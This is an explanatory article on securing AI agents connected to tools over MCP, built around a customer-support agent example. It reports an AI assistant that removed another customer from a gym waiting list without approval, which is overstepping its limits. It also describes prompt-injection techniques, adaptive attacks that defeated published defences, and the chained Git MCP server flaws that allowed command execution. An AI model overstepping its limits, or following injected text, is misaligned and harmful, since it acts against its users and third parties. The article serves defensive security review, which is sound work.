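# Securing Software Systems That Connect to AI Agents and Tools, and Reviewing Those Connections

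## Agents, tools and conventional security review

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool is a function that runs at the model's request, such as a database query, a file write or an email, and so lets the model's text affect other systems. An integration is the connection between an agent and a tool, data source or service, together with its permissions. Integrations allow text from outside an organisation to steer actions that software takes with the organisation's own permissions, a problem that a plain chatbot does not have. Each added tool gives outside text another way to reach the agent or another action to trigger.

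Until recently, developers had to connect each tool to each AI application by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools, removed much of that work. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, the libraries developers build on, a fourfold rise within the year. It also reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory of connectors. The MCP project's announcement of the same day, Model Context Protocol (2026), puts monthly downloads at close to half a billion and total downloads of the TypeScript and Python kits at more than a billion each.

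The two monthly figures may cover different sets of libraries. Both count downloads, and automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so neither figure measures the number of users or running integrations. The directory count is more reliable, but it leaves out every server that Anthropic does not list.

### A support agent and a request for one more tool

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent with three tools, which let it read customers' tickets, look up their accounts and email replies. The product team wants to add a fourth tool that fetches web pages, because customers keep pasting links to courier tracking pages and error messages that the agent can't open.

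| Tool | What it does | Who can write the text it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Returns the text of a ticket | Anyone who can open a ticket |
| Account lookup | Returns a customer's name, plan and payments | Mostly the company, though customers fill in some fields |
| Email sender | Sends a reply from the support address | The mail system, which returns a delivery status |
| Web-page fetcher (requested) | Requests a web address and returns the page's text | Whoever controls the page |

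Even without the fetcher, this agent goes beyond what some governments advise. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a task that involves customers' payment records is hard to call non-sensitive.

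In ordinary security work, a trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that warrant different levels of trust. A customer's ticket crosses one when it reaches the company's system, and the text of a web page would cross another on its way to the model. The NSA advises organisations to place agents, plugins, models and end users in different trust zones, each with its own controls, and not to let a privileged backend model accept input from a user-facing plugin without checks.

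NIST, the US standards institute, defines an attack surface in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that every component of an agent widens that surface, citing web search as one source that can put an attacker's text before the model. At present, an outsider has to open a ticket or edit an account field to reach the support agent. Adding the fetcher would make any page the agent might visit a possible entry point.

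A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want from it. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, include three kinds of adversary in their threat model for MCP. The first has no access to the agent but can write text that it will read. The second publishes or compromises the software that supplies the agent's tools. The third is the agent itself, which can do harm through well-formed calls while trying to do its assigned task, even when nobody is attacking. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which sell products in this area, so they may somewhat overstate the urgency. Their classification is still useful, and a threat model for ordinary software would rarely include the third kind of adversary.

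Least privilege is the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. The US National Academies apply it to both people and system elements. For the account lookup, it would mean read-only access to the account behind the current ticket and no access to other customers' accounts. Designers often miss this. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that has access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

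### The path of one tool call

A customer complains in a support ticket that the company charged her twice in September. A support worker opens the ticket and tells the agent to deal with it. The agent has already read the ticket and will look up her account next.

Before the support agent calls a tool, its software collects a list of the available tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the "host", which here is the support agent's own software. The host runs a separate connecting component, called an MCP client, for each tool server. A tool server is the program that offers tools to an agent over MCP and carries out the calls, and it may run on the same machine as the host or on a supplier's. When the client requests a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, input format and description. The tool's supplier writes the description,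 and the model learns from it what the tool does. The host combines the lists from all its servers into one set for the model. The call then goes as follows.

1. The host puts the worker's request into the context window, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. The company's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the ticket are in there too.
2. The model outputs a short structured text that names the account-lookup tool and supplies an account number. Nothing has happened to any account yet, because the model can only produce text.
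3. The host intercepts that text, works out which server offers the tool, and has the MCP client for that server send the call. Here the host can still apply a rule of its own, or show the call to a person and wait.
4. The tool server receives the call and checks the inputs.
5. The tool runs its query against the accounts database, using whatever credential the company gave the server.
6. The server returns the payment history to the client, and the host adds it to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text and chooses another step, perhaps an email to the customer or perhaps a further lookup.

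The steps repeat until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call. The agent may have made a dozen calls in response to the one sentence the worker typed. After the first call, the context window contains text from a customer and a database as well as the worker's sentence.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these messages, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically based on the context and the user's prompts. Servers *must* validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but the specification only recommends, using the word *should*, that a person be able to refuse a call. An application that never shows anyone a tool call can therefore still comply with the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, each application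 also decides how to manage the text that goes to the model. The July 2026 revision changed how the messages are sent, but they still follow the path described above.

Security teams already know how to examine the client, the server, the database and the credential, which are ordinary software. The difference from an older integration is that the model chooses each next call based on whatever is in its context window.

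### What a conventional review examines

A security review determines whether an organisation may use a system or a change to it, and on what conditions. According to Errico and colleagues, engineers used to connect two systems by reading the specification of the interface, reviewing its security properties and writing a connector with suitable guardrails and error handling. The review of such a connector usually covers the following.

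- In the design, reviewers trace where data goes, mark the trust boundaries and compare the result with a threat model.
- They read the code, and run static analysis tools that follow data through a program without executing it and flag likely flaws.
- They check the dependencies, meaning the outside libraries the code relies on, for known vulnerabilities and for signs that nobody maintains them any more.
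- They compare the permissions (accounts, keys, network access) with what the task needs.
- In a penetration test, people with an attacker's skills try to break into a running copy.

The web-page fetcher might be a hundred lines of code around a well-known library. A competent reviewer would ask whether someone could use it to reach addresses inside the company's own network, which is an old and serious flaw in software that fetches addresses on request. The reviewer would also want a limit on page size, a current version of the library, and no access to database credentials. An agent needs these protections as much as any other program does. The NSA advises organisations that audit code to apply their most stringent procedure to MCP servers, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want AI security handled within existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate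 discipline.

With those points fixed, the fetcher would very likely pass review, because it holds no secrets and changes no records. But the reviewers would be relying on three assumptions that hold well enough for most software and less well for an agent.

### Three assumptions that an agent weakens

Reviewers read code before release because they can work out the possible paths through a fixed code base. Errico and colleagues argue that this is not possible for agents, because prompts and instructions specify an agent, its behaviour depends on the data it encounters while running, and nobody can determine beforehand the exact sequence of tools it will use. They add that people want this flexibility, because an agent that hits an error should try another way.

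Reviewers can still learn a good deal from the support agent's code, even though the agent's behaviour depends on its input, as every program's does. The code and permissions together limit what the agent can do. If no tool can delete an account, the agent can't delete one by that route, whatever the model outputs. But the code doesn't show which permitted actions the agent will take, or in what order. For example, it doesn't specify that a lookup comes before an email, or which account's details may go into which message. Two runs may also differ. The NSA describes a travel request that one agent links to an earlier email about holiday plans and another treats as new, and calls such behaviour "often outside the scope of traditional information security practices". A malicious actor can exploit the difference by preparing the context in advance.

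**Input is data unless a parser fails.** A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input. The best-known failure of this kind is SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database engine executes part of it as a command because the program pasted the text straight into a query. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the engine can never treat a value as a command. Reviewers know to look for places where a programmer forgot to do this.

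There is no such place to look in a language model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A ticket can therefore be well formed, pass every check on its length and characters, and still contain a sentence that the model follows as though the support worker had typed it. This is called prompt injection, and it can work without any parser failing. The fetcher's hundred lines could be free of bugs and still deliver such a sentence from a web page.

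**An agent's credential does not show whose instructions it is carrying out.** The accounts database checks the credential on each query and answers if it belongs to the support agent. That is reasonable for an ordinary program, which does what its owner wrote it to do. But the support agent presents the same credential whether the query stems from the worker's request, a line in a customer's ticket or something on a fetched page. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity made every call.

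That scenario is invented, but a smaller gap between identity and intent has already occurred without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant using an Australian gym's booking system. To get its user into classes, the assistant booked further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

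## Prompt injection and why it is hard to remove

Prompt injection, in which text in the context window makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent, for instance through a chat box on the company's website. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants the text where the agent will read it later. In David C's example, a recruiter has a language model score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The model treats the sentence as part of its instructions. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts it first on its list for applications built on language models.

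Indirect injection is the bigger worry for the support agent. Support workers, who give the agent its instructions, have little reason to attack it, but anyone can open a ticket. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) groups tickets with web pages, PDFs, emails and code repositories as external content that an attacker may control. The worker who tells the agent to deal with a ticket may never notice the sentence that changed what the agent did, particularly if it is in a quoted message at the bottom.

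### Jailbreaks, SQL injection and ordinary mistakes

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model designer's rules, usually to obtain content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, someone works against the user and harms particular people by leaking their data or deleting their files. A customer who talks a company's chatbot into revealing another customer's records doesn't fit either description neatly. Natanzi and Tang allow for such overlaps by treating jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection.

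The distinction matters when a security team reads test results. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may do little against injection, because the attacker usually wants an action that the model's developer permits, such as forwarding an email.

SQL injection depends on exact syntax, and a string that works once will generally keep working until somebody fixes the query. A prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence, and the same sentence may succeed on one run and fail on the next. This makes prompt injection harder to reproduce and to confirm as fixed.

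A model's own mistakes differ from injection because no attacker causes them. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list was pursuing its user's goal, and the incident report mentions no attacker. If the support agent misreads an account number and emails one customer's payment records to another, the damage may be as bad as that from an injection, and tighter permissions would limit both. The company can estimate how often such misreadings happen by checking last month's tickets, but it can't estimate the risk of injection that way, because attackers look for inputs that make the agent fail, including ones that never come up in ordinary use.

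### An email that says "forward this to accounts"

The definition of prompt injection refers to an attacker, so whether an instruction counts as prompt injection depends on who may instruct the agent to do what. Suppose the agent reads an email sent to the support address, with an invoice attached, that says "forward this to accounts". Whether this is prompt injection depends on whether the sender is allowed to tell the agent to forward the email.

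If a support worker has told the agent to route incoming messages to the right department, the agent should forward the email, and it can use the sender's sentence to decide where. If the worker asked only for a summary and the agent forwards the email anyway, it has followed an instruction from someone with no authority over it. Whether this counts as an attack depends on the sender's intent. A sender who wrote the sentence for a human reader has not attacked anyone, but the model has still made the error that an attacker would exploit.

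The invoice might also be a fake that the sender hopes the accounts department will pay. That is ordinary invoice fraud aimed at a person, and an agent instructed to route messages did nothing wrong by passing it on. Suppose instead that the email asks the agent to attach another customer's payment history and gives an outside address for "accounts". If the agent complies, this is clearly an injection, because a customer may have her own message routed but has no authority over anyone else's records.

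So neither a person nor a filter can reliably label the email from its wording alone. The company first has to decide who may ask the agent for which actions. Attackers exploit this. Many of the injections that succeeded in the tests by Nasr and colleagues were not obviously harmful and did not openly contradict the user. Some presented the attacker's action as company policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A detector strict enough to catch such text would also flag a lot of legitimate business correspondence.

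A model that scores well on an injection benchmark can still judge claims of authority poorly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the models' capabilities and safety tests, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. In a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5 did. The audit did not involve support tickets, but a ticket might contain a claim of this kind, such as "the finance director has approved this".

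### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases but few had protected them. After a decade of compromises, better defaults made the flaw rare. David C fears that prompt injection attacks will rise in the same way but that the flaw will not become rare afterwards. The argument for this view has four premises, and defenders have a reply to each.

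Instructions and data reach the model in one sequence. The host that assembles the sequence can distinguish the two, but it cannot force the model to do the same. David C reports that Microsoft found that marking data as separate from instructions makes injection harder, and adds that even putting outside content inside XML tags can help. However, these labels are more text in the same sequence, so their effect depends on how the model responds to them.

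Nothing enforces the difference. A parameterised query, the standard fix for SQL injection, works no matter what the values contain. Some ARM processors enforce a comparable separation in memory by tagging each area with its purpose. Such a mechanism also stops attacks that nobody has invented yet. A language model has no component like this. Defenders reply by adding a check outside the model, usually an input classifier that reads each ticket and blocks suspicious ones. But the classifier is typically a neural network as well, so this moves the problem of telling instructions from data to a second model. (Ordinary code can enforce rules on the agent's actions, as designs built around the model do, but that limits what an injection can achieve and leaves the injection itself possible.)

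The model therefore has to learn to separate instructions from data, and it learns this imperfectly. Developers train models to give instructions from the company and the user priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. The model can't ignore the data, because a support ticket about a double charge should lead to an account lookup. It has to let the ticket influence its actions in some ways and not in others, and no rule of grammar separates the two. One could reply that imperfect training may still be good enough, since people accept spam filters that make mistakes.

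Finally, an attacker can search for the failures. A model that resists 99.9% of the injections in a test set may still fail against an attacker who keeps rewriting them until one works. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Defenders can make the search harder by training the model on attacks found this way, giving outsiders little feedback, and closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

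I would not call this argument a proof, and David C does not present it as one. He writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The premises establish that current models offer no guarantee against injection, but tests are needed to show how often an attack will succeed.

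### What happened when researchers attacked the defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but they used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated attacks not adapted to the defence. In the main adaptive method for prompt injection, a language model proposes wordings, the defended system runs on each one, and a second model scores how close the attempt came to succeeding. The best wordings become the starting point for the next round.

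Most of the injection tests ran on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which an agent uses tools such as email and workplace chat. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and the researchers used 80 such pairs. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task, whether or not it also finished the user's.

Two of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search raised them above 95% for both defences.

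Training on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case the researchers tried, often because the attacker's text imitated a system-level instruction. Nasr and colleagues note that training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise in image recognition. Image models became meaningfully more robust when developers generated new, optimised attacks during training, but only against the kinds of attack used. Nasr and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against training on old attacks than against hardening in general.

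Among the classifiers, the search beat Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time. The researchers still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when it was given no details of this design, and 95% of the time when it was given full details.

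More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset where the researchers compared human attacks with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that someone writing to a support desk would lack. The search against the classifiers had access to each detector's confidence score, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. An outsider who opens a ticket sees, at most, an email in reply. But they may be able to rent the same model, build a rough copy of the agent and practise on it unobserved. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them using different procedures. The study does establish that a low success rate against a fixed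 list of attacks is very weak evidence of security.

### Results for the newest models

Developers have reported much lower rates since then, in tests that are harder than the old fixed lists. One common benchmark for indirect prompt injection comes from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model can evidently change the risk by a factor of ten.

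Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The browser tests are the best support for that view. The Decoder reports, citing the Opus 5 system card, that no attack on browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios. This result is impressive, but the sample is limited. Even if the scenarios were drawn at random from all those an attacker might try, seeing no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That limit may not hold for real attacks, because attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

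Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection evaluation, without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model simply as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection".

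A company might well choose a cheaper model for a support desk, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which is built for quick, repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use environments. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when operating a graphical interface. Most of these tests left out the production safeguards.

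The kind of work the agent does can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat compared February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Neither setting is a support desk, so a company can't assume these percentages apply to its own agent and has to test the agent it intends to run.

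### One per cent, a hundred times

A success rate for one attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every one of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending a hundred tickets takes little effort. A 1% success rate is a realistic starting point, since Anthropic once reported that rate for an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

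Real attempts are not independent, however, as the published results show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for an older model after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The last column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
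| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rate is lower than the prediction in every row. One likely reason is that the average combines situations with very different success rates. Suppose an agent handles a hundred kinds of task, and an injection succeeds 10% of the time on ten of them and never on the other ninety. The average is 1%. After a hundred attempts at each kind of task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded at least once on each of the ten weak ones, so the overall rate is 10% instead of the 63% that the 1% average would predict. Near-copies of a failed attack also tend to fail for the same reason. And a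 company that notices a run of odd tickets or failed tool calls can intervene before the hundredth attempt.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker, because both people and search programs use failed attempts to improve later ones. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called Data Sentinel, the automated attacker failed at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into text that worked. A per-attempt success rate measured early in that search would have badly underestimated the final result. An attacker who finds wording that works on one company's support agent can also send it again, or try it on other companies that use the same model, with much better odds than the first attempt had.

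The formula is therefore most useful as a warning against treating 1% as safe. It can't forecast how many attacks will succeed against a given agent, because that depends on how varied the attempts are, what the attacker can observe and how quickly the company reacts. For a web-page fetcher, even the number of attempts is hard to estimate, because every visit to a page the attacker controls gives the attacker another attempt.

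David C advises teams to design their systems on the assumption that some prompt injection attempts will succeed. He defines the potential impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the case of the support agent, an attacker could read tickets, look up customers' accounts and send email from the company's address. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

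## Why individually safe tools can be unsafe together

Each of the support agent's three tools could pass a careful security review. The ticket reader can't change anything, the account lookup can't send data outside the company, and the email sender can't access customer records. But an attacker who gains control of the agent through a ticket can make it look up a customer's account and email out the details. The attack combines the tools, and it works even when each one functions as designed.

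The argument against approving tools one at a time runs as follows.

1. A review of one tool establishes what that tool can do when something calls it.
2. The host puts every tool's results into the same context window, and the model can copy anything in that window into a later call to any other tool.
3. Someone who writes text that one tool returns can sometimes choose the model's next call, through prompt injection.
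4. Some harms require several capabilities, and an agent can have all of them even if none of its tools does.

It follows that a set of tools can be unsafe even when reviewers were right to approve each one.

In an agent, the model passes data between tools while it runs, so a reviewer who draws the data flows has to draw an arrow from every tool to every other. Ordinary software also combines parts that are harmless alone, such as a laptop's programs that read files and programs that send data over the network, but a reviewer can read the code that passes data from one to the other. A model that resists injection better makes an attack less likely, but the tools can still be unsafe together unless attacks never succeed.

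Checking tools in pairs isn't enough either. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with tools that may run only in certain zones of a company's network. If one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, every pair shares a zone but no zone allows all three. Data theft can work the same way, since the account lookup and the email sender are harmless together until something lets in text from an outsider.

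Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft also describe a violation in which no data leaves the organisation. A database tool has the access controls that confidential records require, but a planning tool has only the weaker controls for internal documents. When an agent passes confidential records from the database tool to the planning tool, the planning tool handles them without the required protection.

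As evidence that such problems are common, Schneider and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who ran automated tests on 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which appeared only when several tools ran. This suggests that testing tools one at a time would miss many vulnerabilities, though the result comes from one testing method and doesn't measure how often real attackers use several tools.

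### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to send data out, even if the tool only loads an image. He also counts a link that the agent offers for a user to click.

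By June 2025, researchers had reported such attacks against products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. According to Willison, the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel, which left the model as susceptible as before. This works when one company controls the whole product, but MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and then no supplier can close the channel for them. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely.

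The support agent already has all three capabilities, because it reads strangers' tickets, looks up accounts and sends email. A reviewer who only checks whether the trifecta is present will therefore get the same answer with or without the web-page fetcher. The reviewer has to count to see what the fetcher changes.

### Counting theft paths

A theft path starts at a source of untrusted text, passes through a store of private data and ends at an outbound channel. Since the model can connect any of these to any other,

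potential theft paths = sources of untrusted text × private data stores × outbound channels.

The existing agent has one of each, so the count is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The fetcher adds a second source. It is also a second outbound channel, because requesting a web address reveals that address to the site's owner, and the model could write a customer's details into the address. The count is now 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

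| Attacker's text arrives in | Private data comes from | Data leaves by | What the reviewer should notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket | Account database | Email | This path exists today. Restricting the agent to replies doesn't close it, because the attacker may have opened the ticket |
| A ticket | Account database | Web request | It remains open even if a person approves every email |
| A web page | Account database | Email | If the agent can only reply to tickets, the page's owner receives nothing unless they also opened the ticket |
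| A web page | Account database | Web request | The attacker needs only a page that the agent will visit |

Customers fill in some of the account database's fields, so an attacker could put instructions in their own record. When the agent reads that record, the instructions could cause it to look up another customer's. This makes the database a source as well as a private store, and the counts become 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 before the fetcher is added and 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 after.

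The same tool adds more paths to an agent that already has many connections. If an agent has *S* sources, *P* private stores and *O* outbound channels, a tool that is both a source and a channel adds *P*(*S* + *O* + 1) paths. For the support agent, the fetcher adds three paths, or four if customers can write to the database. For an agent with five sources, four stores and three channels, it would add 36 paths to the existing 60. Approving a tool for one agent therefore doesn't justify approving it for another.

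The reviewer has to examine each path, because some will turn out to be closed. A permission may block one, and another may require information that outsiders can't get. The total also depends on how the reviewer defines the categories. If tickets contain personal details and the agent can open any customer's tickets, they form a second private store and every count above doubles. The counts are useful for comparing versions of one agent, but they don't measure how likely an attack is.

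The count also helps a reviewer decide which restriction to ask for. If the company could stop the model from writing data into the addresses it requests, the fetcher would still be a source but would no longer be an outbound channel. Leaving aside the customer-written fields, the count would fall from four to two.

### Harm without theft

The formula leaves out attacks that steal nothing. A ticket could make the support agent send false refund notices from the company's address without looking up any account. If the company later adds a tool that closes accounts, a ticket could make the agent use that too.

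Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. Meta published the rule in October 2025, drawing on Willison's trifecta and on a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
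- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for instance by overwriting a file or cancelling an order. An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously. Meta requires that it at least be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

Willison's trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, whereas the Rule of Two limits an agent's design and also covers destructive actions. The rule applies to a session, meaning work done within one context window, so an agent may use all three properties as long as it never has all three at once. Meta says that an agent can change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to anything sensitive, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems.

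Meta shows how to remove each property in turn from an email assistant. But the support desk can't accept messages only from trusted senders, because its job is to read messages from strangers, and its agent needs account access to answer the customer who was charged twice. The company would therefore have to control what the agent sends, either by having a person approve its emails or by limiting who can receive them. Adding the fetcher would create a second channel that needs the same control.

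Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it filled the gap in his own, but later noticed that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy input with the ability to change state. That pair can do harm without any private data, and Willison pointed out that an exception for it would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters, whether or not it holds private data. On his reading, an agent without access to such systems can change things only where no serious damage is possible, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

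Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule easier to misapply. A support agent might be able to close tickets but not look up accounts. It reads untrustworthy text and changes state. By Ayzenberg's definition, it also has access to a sensitive system, because the ticket queue matters to the company, so it needs supervision. A reviewer who takes "sensitive" to mean "confidential" would count only the first two properties and approve it. For destructive actions, it is safer to ask whether an outsider's text can reach the agent and whether the agent can change anything the company would mind losing.

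The session limit can also fail when an agent saves notes for later sessions. In one session, the agent may read a hostile page and save the attacker's instructions in its notes. A later session with account access can then read those instructions as the agent's own notes. The limit works only if the company treats saved notes as untrusted input.

Many useful agents need all three properties. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule easily, such as background processes where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also cautions that users may confirm warnings blindly. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

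### Three flaws in a Git server

A second tool can make a flaw in the first much worse, as happened with Anthropic's reference tool server for Git, a program that tracks changes to files. The server lets an agent run common Git commands. In 2025, Cyata, a company that sells controls for AI agents, found three flaws in the server, which it describes in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. An attacker could exploit them through prompt injection, for example by putting instructions in a project's documentation. Each flaw has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

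- The tool that creates repositories accepted any location on the machine that the server could reach, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute.
- A user could start the server with a setting that restricted it to one repository, but the server didn't check later calls against that setting, as OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records.
- Two tools passed text from the model to Git without checking it, so Git treated text that looked like a command-line option as an option. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists the result as arbitrary file overwrites.

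With the Git server alone, an attacker could turn a private folder into a repository and have the agent read its contents. Cyata notes that this puts the files into the context window but doesn't directly send them anywhere. To steal them, the attacker would need another tool that can send data out.

Connecting a filesystem server, which reads and writes files, alongside the Git server allowed a worse attack, in which someone who controlled the agent could run commands of their choice on the user's machine. Git takes settings from files in a repository, and some settings make it run a command whenever it processes a file. The Git server could create a repository and process files in it but had no general way to write those settings. The filesystem server could write them but couldn't run Git. Cyata found that most setups had either the filesystem server or a code editor that could write files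 itself, though it adds that some of these routes are now more restricted.

Severity scores for the separate flaws don't show this. The Hacker News (2026) gives the unchecked repository restriction 7.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 6.3 on a newer one. OSV lists it at 6.4, or medium. A company that prioritized repairs by these scores could easily have put off fixing the Git server, even on machines where it let an attacker run commands.

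Cyata first reported the missing location checks on 24 June 2025, and its report was marked as merely informative the next day. Its second report, on 6 July, showed how the flaws could be used to run commands. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The CVE entries appeared on 17 December. According to INCIBE, version 2025.9.25 had already removed the tool that creates repositories. Cyata advises users to run version 2025.12.18 or later and to check which servers they run together.

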